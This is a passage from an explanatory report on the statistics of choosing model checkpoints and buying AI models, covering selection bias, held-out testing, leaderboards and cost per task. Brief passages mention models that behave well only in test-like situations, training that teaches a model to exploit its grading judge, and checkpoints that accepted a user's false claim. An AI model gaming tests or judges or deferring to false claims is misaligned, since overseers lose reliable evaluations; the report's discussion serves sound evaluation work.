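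Hu and Tang tested rules that demand stronger evidence before accepting a change, and none beat greedy acceptance, which keeps anything that scores better, over whole runs. One rule required a significant result on McNemar's test. With 16 tasks, a rewrite can pass only if it wins at least five more tasks than it loses, a lead of 31 points. That rule accepted three changes in 32 loops, while greedy acceptance took 69, of which 19 were harmful. It avoided the harmful changes but missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on sorting questions. Another rule picked the best rewrite on half the tasks and kept it only if it also won on the other half. It finished 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be chance.

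Greedy acceptance may already be stricter than it looks, because a new version has to beat the current version's inflated score on the reused tasks. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In their data, changes accepted later in a loop were overstated by less than their formula for fresh tasks predicts. This is consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate the cause.

A small set of tasks can also be good enough for searching even when its scores are too inaccurate to report. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions. With 16 validation tasks, its measured improvement on sorting questions was 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. Using 256 tasks with the same total amount of testing did not lead to better instructions, because the smaller set let GEPA try about ten times as many versions. MIPROv2, a similar program that tries a fixed list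 of instructions, did benefit from the larger set, gaining 11.4 points with 256 tasks and 5.8 with 16.

Testing only the starting and current instructions on 64 tasks that weren't used for choosing takes a tenth of the evaluations that a 16-task loop uses to choose. This removes the average overstatement, though a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. With 128 tasks, the typical error falls to 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred tasks.

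### Choosing the version with the fewest failures

Laboratories also compare versions by how often they do something harmful, and choosing the version with the best result makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose eight checkpoints all fail in 3% of situations of some kind, and the laboratory tests each one on its own 300 scenarios. Each checkpoint fails nine times on average, with a standard deviation of about three. The lowest of the eight counts is about five on average, a measured rate of 1.7%. The checkpoint with that count is no safer than the others, and on 300 new scenarios it would fail about nine times.

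The effect is stronger when a laboratory sets a limit. If it will release only a version that measures below 2%, a checkpoint with a true rate of 3% has an 11% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of eight such checkpoints passes is 61%. The limit therefore becomes more lenient as the laboratory submits more versions.

Rare failures are the hardest to detect. A version with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 41% chance of passing 300 scenarios without a failure, and among eight such versions at least one almost certainly will. Even if only one version is tested, it could have a true failure rate of 1% and still pass all 300 about one time in 20.

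If all eight checkpoints face the same 300 scenarios and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest observed failure rate is less misleading, averaging about 2%. Pooling the results also helps. With separate scenarios, the eight checkpoints produce about 72 failures in 2,400 tests, for an estimated common rate of 3% with a standard error of 0.35 points. If the counts differ no more than expected by chance, shrinkage would pull every checkpoint's estimate close to that common rate.

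*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested six models five times each on 100 prompts designed to make them produce harmful answers. Between repeats, the share of safe answers from a single model had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points. With that much noise, the safest-looking of eight equally safe models would appear, on average, almost 7 points safer than it is. The paper's method for making models safer produced gains much larger than this noise, so a test of 100 prompts can still detect a big improvement.

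Some differences between versions are real. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training data. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five repeats. The models answered at temperature zero, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between the models. A laboratory could benefit from choosing the least harmful one, but it should not report that result as typical of the training method. All five were much more harmful than the model before fine-tuning.

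If a model version behaves well only in situations that resemble tests, adding more scenarios of the same kind does not help, as with any biased benchmark. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the repeated choice of models by their test results as a kind of evolution. Because the tests measure good behavior imperfectly, models that only appear well-behaved can survive too. The simulation varies how closely test results match a model's real value to estimate how likely the tests are to favor a malevolent model, but it cannot show how often this happens in practice.

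### A procedure for choosing

Before seeing any scores, the laboratory should write down its rule for choosing a version and which version it will use if the tests show no clear winner. For supervised fine-tuning, the last checkpoint is a reasonable default, and for a change to an existing product, it is the current version. The rule for *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a language model built mainly for Tamil, was fixed before the pilot runs. A checkpoint had to match an earlier version on translation and tool use and pass a set of safety questions. Among those that qualified, the developers would take the earliest one within two points of the best chat score. A margin like this stops developers from preferring a checkpoint because of a tiny lead.

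It is better to choose a checkpoint or variant on tasks that training did not use. *PragReST* generated a new pool of questions, drew 100 for each section of its test, and removed any that appeared in the training data. But it graded the answers with the same automatic judge that had supplied the training rewards. If training had taught the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses, choosing by these grades would have favored the checkpoints that exploited them most. A different grading method would have given some protection against this.

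The lab should test only the winner and the default on held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice. Suppose the winner of 11 checkpoints led the final checkpoint, the default, by two points on 300 validation tasks. On 1,000 held-out tasks, its lead is half a point, and one passes where the other fails on 10% of the tasks. The standard error of the lead is one point, so the test doesn't settle which is better. If the lab then tests the runner-up on the same 1,000 tasks, it is choosing again, and those tasks have become part of the validation set.

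A lab should report the number of checkpoints, random seeds and discarded runs, the size of each test, and the held-out scores of both the winner and the default. A reader who sees only the best score cannot tell whether it came from two candidates or 200. The lab should also state which version produced each result. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions safety evaluations throughout training and gives results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. That is better than publishing an earlier snapshot's results, but the scores would still be too favorable if the same tests had helped to pick the checkpoint.

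**A laboratory should keep the default if the lead is unresolved**, especially when the possible gain is small, as it was among the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run, and when a switch means repeating safety tests or adjusting other software. If switching takes no extra work, the higher-scoring version is still the better guess. In Hu and Tang's loops, requiring significant results on 16 tasks led to real gains being rejected. A laboratory that expects large gains should run a bigger test before it gives them up.

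Sometimes no version meets the rule, as happened with the checkpoints in *Agaram 2.5B*. The later ones failed only one question, in which each accepted a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The developers waived that question and took the earliest checkpoint that then qualified. They reported the waiver and their other departures from the plan, and recorded the failed question as a fault of the released model.

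## Choosing a model to buy

After laboratories choose which versions to release, their customers have to rank models too. A firm choosing a model resembles a football team on draft day, because the scores it relies on are noisy, prices rise steeply toward the top, and first place gets most of the attention. But a mistake usually costs the firm much less than the team.

Only one team can have a given player, so teams bid against one another, and the team that most overrates him tends to get him. Any number of firms can use the same model at the seller's posted price, so a firm that overrates the top model doesn't have to outbid anyone. Its mistake is to buy that model when a cheaper one would have worked as well.

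A firm can also test every candidate on its own work for a few hundred dollars before it commits, whereas a football team cannot try out a college player for half a season before drafting him. A customer who pays by use can change models next week, while a drafted player signs for four years. If a firm overpays by $0.60 a task on 10,000 tasks a month, it loses $6,000 a month until it notices. Long contracts, minimum-spending commitments and software built around one model's behavior make the choice harder to reverse, and so more like a draft pick.

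### What firms buy and what they pay

The best evidence on buyers comes from usage records. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It compared each model's price per token (a word or piece of a word) with its score on an index of eight benchmarks. Each additional point went with a 3.9% higher price, so a 20-point lead went with roughly double the price. But the index explained only about 10% of the variation in prices. At nearly any score, some models cost up to a hundred times as much as others.

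In December 2025 the best model scored over 70 on the index, but about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored around 60 or less. Demirer and colleagues infer that for many uses the best models are not worth their higher prices. But token counts mostly reflect a few heavy users with good reason to watch costs. A small firm that always buys the top model would barely affect the totals.

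Buyers also switch quickly, at least within a family of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models lost little. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 was available that February. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model.

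Customers' loyalty to a model is sometimes hard to explain by price or rank. Fradkin (2025) points out in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9% against 60.4%). Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark did not measure, or customers may have stayed out of habit, and neither explanation involves putting too much trust in a leaderboard.

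Price seems to matter less than one would expect. Several companies often sell access to the same open-source model, yet Demirer and colleagues found that a seller who charged 1% more lost only about 1.1% of its usage. But sellers differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software sometimes picks the seller for the customer. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as insensitive to price, with firms paying high prices for critical work and hobbyists moving to cheap models.

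In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff struggled to say what a benchmark score meant for their own work. They said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model and disregard others that might do equally well in practice and suit the city's values better. This comes close to describing overconfidence in a ranking, but the staff were only predicting their own behavior. The city's overview for its staff now shows ratings from 1 to 5 instead of raw scores. That hides small differences, although two nearly equal models can still get different ratings.

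The eight computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) relied less on rankings. Six believed that the best model depends on the context, and four chose by trial and error. One was content with a model that was "not the best, but enough".

Some buyers don't choose the model themselves. In *AusClinBench*, a test of how well models know Australia's medical rules, Epstein (2026) writes from experience as a general practitioner that the seller of clinical software picks the model and doctors rarely learn which one it is.

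None of these studies compared how much better buyers expected their chosen model to be with how much better it was, so there is no equivalent here to the evidence from sports drafts. Usage records show what firms bought but not what they believed, and a firm that pays for the top model may have work valuable enough to justify the price.

### Rankings that change with the prompt

A public leaderboard averages over everybody's prompts, and a particular firm's prompts may be quite unlike the average. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, estimated how much this matters, using about 140,000 votes from Arena and ten widely used models of 2025. Each prompt carries any of ten labels, such as code, math or creativity. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives every AI model a single rating, but in their version the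 rating of model i depends on the prompt:

θ_i(x) = β_0i + x·β_i

Here x lists the prompt's labels as ones and zeros, β_0i is the model's rating on a prompt with no labels, and β_i holds the amount that each label adds or takes away. For a given kind of prompt, the ratings give each model a predicted place, and comparing every pair of models gives it a 95% rank interval. The results for prompts with a single label include these:

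| Model | Code | Problem solving | Creativity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5th (3–8) | 9th (6–10) | 1st (1–2) | 1st (1–1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1st (1–4) | 2nd (1–8) | 4th (2–9) | 10th (6–10) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2nd (1–4) | 3rd (1–8) | 3rd (2–7) | 3rd (2–9) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10th (9–10) | 8th (1–10) | 10th (10–10) | 8th (2–10) |

The predicted ranks change a lot, but most of the intervals are so wide that only a few of the changes are certain. The clearest reversal appears when several labels are combined. Grok-4 ranked 10th and last on complex coding prompts and 1st on creative prompts, and each interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked 2nd (1–3) on the coding prompts and 9th (4–10) on the creative ones. A firm that picked either model for its overall rank could have ended up with one of the worst models for its own work.

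The formula adds up the effects of a prompt's labels, but Avelar Menendez and colleagues did not check whether the effects combine this way. Grok-4 was 5th on prompts labeled only as code but last on a combination of six labels that included code, because the formula summed its weaknesses on the other labels. People also voted for the answer they preferred, which for code may not be the one that works.

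They also studied how prompt length affected the ranking of five older models. Below 14 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was reliably first and Vicuna-7b reliably last. Above 1,127 tokens, every model's interval ran from 1st to 5th. The votes could not separate the five on long prompts, which does not mean they were equally good. Avelar Menendez and colleagues advise choosing by cost, speed or robustness in such cases.

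Benchmarks for business tasks show similar variation. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranked models in different areas of banking, and the order differed substantially between areas. Open-weight models were competitive or leading in several. The paper recommends using public results as a first filter. If a model does well on managing computer systems but badly on regulation, a bank can test it further on regulation alone.

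### What a success is worth

A buyer should begin by deciding what counts as a success on the task, for example a reply to a customer that a supervisor would send unchanged. The next step is to estimate what a success is worth, perhaps from the wages it saves. If a model succeeds on a share p of tasks and costs c per task, and a success is worth V, then

net value per task = p·V − c

Of two models, the more expensive is the better buy only if

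V > (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate)

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses the price of an error instead. If an error costs λ, the buyer wants the model with the lowest c + λ(1 − p). This is also the model with the highest λp − c, because the first expression equals λ minus the second. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length before answering were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20. When the buyer's waiting time was also counted, at up to $5 a minute, they were generally better only if an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold was $100. The models tested are now old, but a buyer who ignores waiting time could still get the threshold badly wrong.

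A wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer. If a share e of answers is wrong without warning, and each one loses the buyer L, the net value becomes p·V − e·L − c. In Epstein's test, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max answered 64.7% of the questions correctly and 32.4% wrongly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 answered 61.8% correctly and 23.5% wrongly, because it more often responded that it did not know. Leaving price aside, Kimi is the better choice if the loss from a wrong answer is more than about a third of the value of a right one, even though it ranks lower on accuracy.

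### A shortlist and a price per task

The shortlist should consist of the models in the top tier of whichever public benchmark is closest to the task, plus one or two cheaper models from lower tiers, since a clearly weaker model may still be the best value. Keeping the list short limits the optimizer's curse.

A model's price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models use very different numbers of tokens. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus models had a high price per token but needed only about 700 tokens per answer. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent had a low price per token but used more than 10,000. Chen and colleagues compared list prices with actual costs in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026). According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), the model with the lower list price cost more to use in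 about a third of 336 comparisons, mainly because of how much text the models generated while reasoning. Cost also varied a lot when the same model answered the same question again, so a buyer needs an average over many tasks.

Some models can cost more than a hundred times as much to run as others. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), agents that answer questions about data cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model, at list prices from October 2026. The software around the model also affects cost. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. A buyer should therefore measure cost with the same software and settings that the finished product will use.

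Some buyers choose the model with the lowest cost per success. This ignores the value lost when tasks fail. At one cent per attempt, a model that succeeds half the time costs only two cents per success, but a firm that earns $50 from each success would pay much more for a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

### Testing on one's own tasks

The buyer then runs every shortlisted model on the same few hundred tasks, drawn at random from recent work because the tasks staff remember tend to be unusual. Like a laboratory choosing a checkpoint, the buyer should fix the scoring rule and a default model before seeing any results. Epstein's plan required the leading model to score 90%, but Epstein raised the standard to 95% after seeing results because it judged one error in ten too many for medical rules. The change made no practical difference, since the leader, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7% with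 an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%, and about 140 questions were too few to show whether it met either standard.

A firm should test models with the same documents and tools they will have in use. Epstein asked each question with and without the text of the rule that governed it. In 684 (86%) of the 791 cases where a model got at least one version of a question wrong, it answered incorrectly from memory but correctly with the rule in front of it. A clinic choosing software that looks up the rule first would therefore learn little from a ranking based on memory. Epstein also kept 112 of the 142 questions private to keep them out of future models' training data, and a firm should do the same with its own tasks.

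The model already in use usually has an unfair advantage, because staff have spent months adjusting the instructions to suit it. In a fair test, staff also make some adjustments to the instructions for each challenger, using tasks that are not in the test.

The price difference between two models should determine how many tasks a buyer tests them on. Suppose one model costs $0.60 more per task and a success is worth $20. The more expensive model's success rate has to be three percentage points higher to make up for its price, so the buyer can ignore smaller differences. If one model succeeds where the other fails on 15% of tasks, testing about 450 tasks would correctly rank two models three points apart 95% of the time. If the buyer also wants to know which model is best for each of four kinds of work, splitting those tasks evenly leaves only about 110 for each kind and doubles the noise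 in each comparison.

A strict statistical test can also hide a difference that matters to a buyer. Epstein found no reliable difference between any two of the five highest-scoring models in the main group, although their scores range from 92.7% down to 82.2%. The test was strict because it corrected for all 378 possible pairs among 28 models. Someone who had decided in advance to compare only GPT-6 Astra Pro with Claude Fable 5, the highest and lowest of the five, would have good evidence that GPT-6 Astra Pro knows the Australian rules better. The gap between them is 10.5 points, or about 2.6 standard errors even without pairing the questions.

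### An example with three models

Suppose a firm tests three models on 400 of its own tasks.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | $1.00 | $1.22 |
| B | 81% | $0.40 | $0.49 |
| C | 74% | $0.10 | $0.14 |

A and B get different results on 60 of the 400 tasks (15%). A wins 32 of these and B wins 28, so A leads by one point. The paired formula gives this gap a standard error of √((0.15 − 0.01²)/400), or 1.9 points. A fair coin would give 32 or more heads in 60 tosses about 35% of the time, so the test does not show that A is better than B.

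Even if the one-point lead were exactly right, A would cost $0.60 more per task and succeed on one more task in every hundred. Each extra success would cost $60, so A would be worth buying only if a success were worth more than that.

The firm should also shrink its estimate of A's lead, because A was chosen for comparison as the top scorer. Suppose the true gaps between models in the same public tier have a standard deviation of 2 points. The firm should then count only 2²/(2² + 1.94²), or 52%, of the measured lead. The expected lead falls to about half a point, and A is worth its extra cost only if a success is worth more than about $116.

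B leads C by seven points. If their results differ on 20% of the tasks, or 80 tasks, B succeeds on 54 of those and C on 26. The standard error of the lead is then 2.2 points, so the lead is more than three standard errors. B costs $0.30 more per task, so it is the better buy if a success is worth more than about $4.30 (0.30/0.07). The lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 11.3 points, which means the threshold is between about $2.70 and $11. A firm whose successes are worth $50 can ignore this uncertainty, but one whose successes are worth $5 might want a larger test.

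At face value, without shrinkage, the net value per task is:

| Value of a success | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.64 | $1.22 | $1.38 |
| $10 | $7.20 | $7.70 | $7.30 |
| $50 | $40.00 | $40.10 | $36.90 |
| $100 | $81.00 | $80.60 | $73.90 |

C has the lowest cost per success but is the best choice only in the first row. In the last row, A is ahead by $0.40, but if the firm believes only half of A's lead, B is ahead by $0.10.

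The more expensive model can be the better purchase even when its lead is unresolved. If a success is worth $200, a lead of only about half a point is worth about $1.03 a task. That is more than the extra $0.60 a task that A costs, so A is the better bet despite about a 35% chance that B is the better model. The firm may still want a larger test. Ranking two models one point apart correctly 95% of the time takes about 4,100 tasks, and running them through both models would cost about $5,700. At 10,000 tasks a month, a real one-point lead would be worth $20,000 a month, so the test could quickly pay for itself.

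A firm that already uses B should add the cost of switching. Suppose adapting the software and repeating the safety checks costs $20,000, and the firm will replace A with something newer after four months. Spread over 40,000 tasks, the switching cost adds $0.50 to the price of each task. At face value, A would then pay off only if a success were worth more than $110.

The firm may also be able to use more than one model. If it can check results cheaply, for example by running a program's tests, it can give every task to C and pass only the failures to B. C fails on 26% of tasks, so the average cost per task is $0.10 + 0.26 × $0.40, or about $0.20. At least one of the two models succeeds on 350 of the 400 tasks (87.5%). The combination costs about half as much as B alone and succeeds more often than A. A football team can't do this because it has to choose one player before it sees how either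 turns out. If the firm has to pay a person to check every answer, though, the checking may cost more than the models.

### When first place is worth paying for

Rank matters when the gap is large and the work is valuable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even with only 100 projects, a gap of 20 points would be about three standard errors. If a finished project is worth $200, the gap is worth about $40 per project attempted, so the better model could cost many dollars more per attempt and still be the better buy, even after shrinkage.

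A gap of about the same size separates Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on December 1, 2026, from the strongest closed models. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on programming tasks that it had kept out of training, drawn from its own businesses, which range from retail to chip design. Ergo passed 65.4% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3% and GPT-6 Astra passed 80.8%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5. If so, Opus is the better buy when a successful task is worth more than about four and a half times what Opus costs per task, or about $4.50 if Opus costs $1.00 a task. Most programming work that a firm would otherwise pay a person to do is worth far more than that.

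A firm that can recognize failures could again use both. Trying Ergo on every task, then Opus on the 35% that Ergo fails, would cost about 45% as much as using Opus for everything, and at least as many tasks would succeed. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the tasks Ergo fails are likely to be the long and expensive ones.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, where Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. Ergo may have been trained on problems more like the public ones, or Amazon's work may require different skills. In either case, a firm with work like Amazon's that relied on the public ranking would have chosen a model that fails more than twice as often on its tasks.

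The price ratio also depends on the task. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Adam Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and Opus 5.5 cost $1.04, or three to five times as much, not ten. Bien judged Opus worth the difference, partly because it followed the required format more closely and asked before including a personal detail about a guest. This was one run of each model, but it shows the kind of difference a pass rate can miss.

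The top-ranked model can also be worth paying for when only an exceptional result has any value, as when a firm enters a design contest or looks for a drug candidate better than every existing one. A football team that needs an elite quarterback is in the same position. As in the calculation for two football players, a model whose average is half a standard deviation higher is 4.6 times as likely to produce a result at least three standard deviations above the weaker model's average.

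But a firm can run a model as often as it likes. For the price of one attempt with the stronger model, it could make ten with a model that costs a tenth as much. The stronger model is only 4.6 times as likely to produce an exceptional result on each attempt, so the cheaper model would produce more of them for the same money. This works only if the firm can recognize the best attempt and the attempts take different approaches. Otherwise the extra attempts add little, and the stronger model is worth its higher price.
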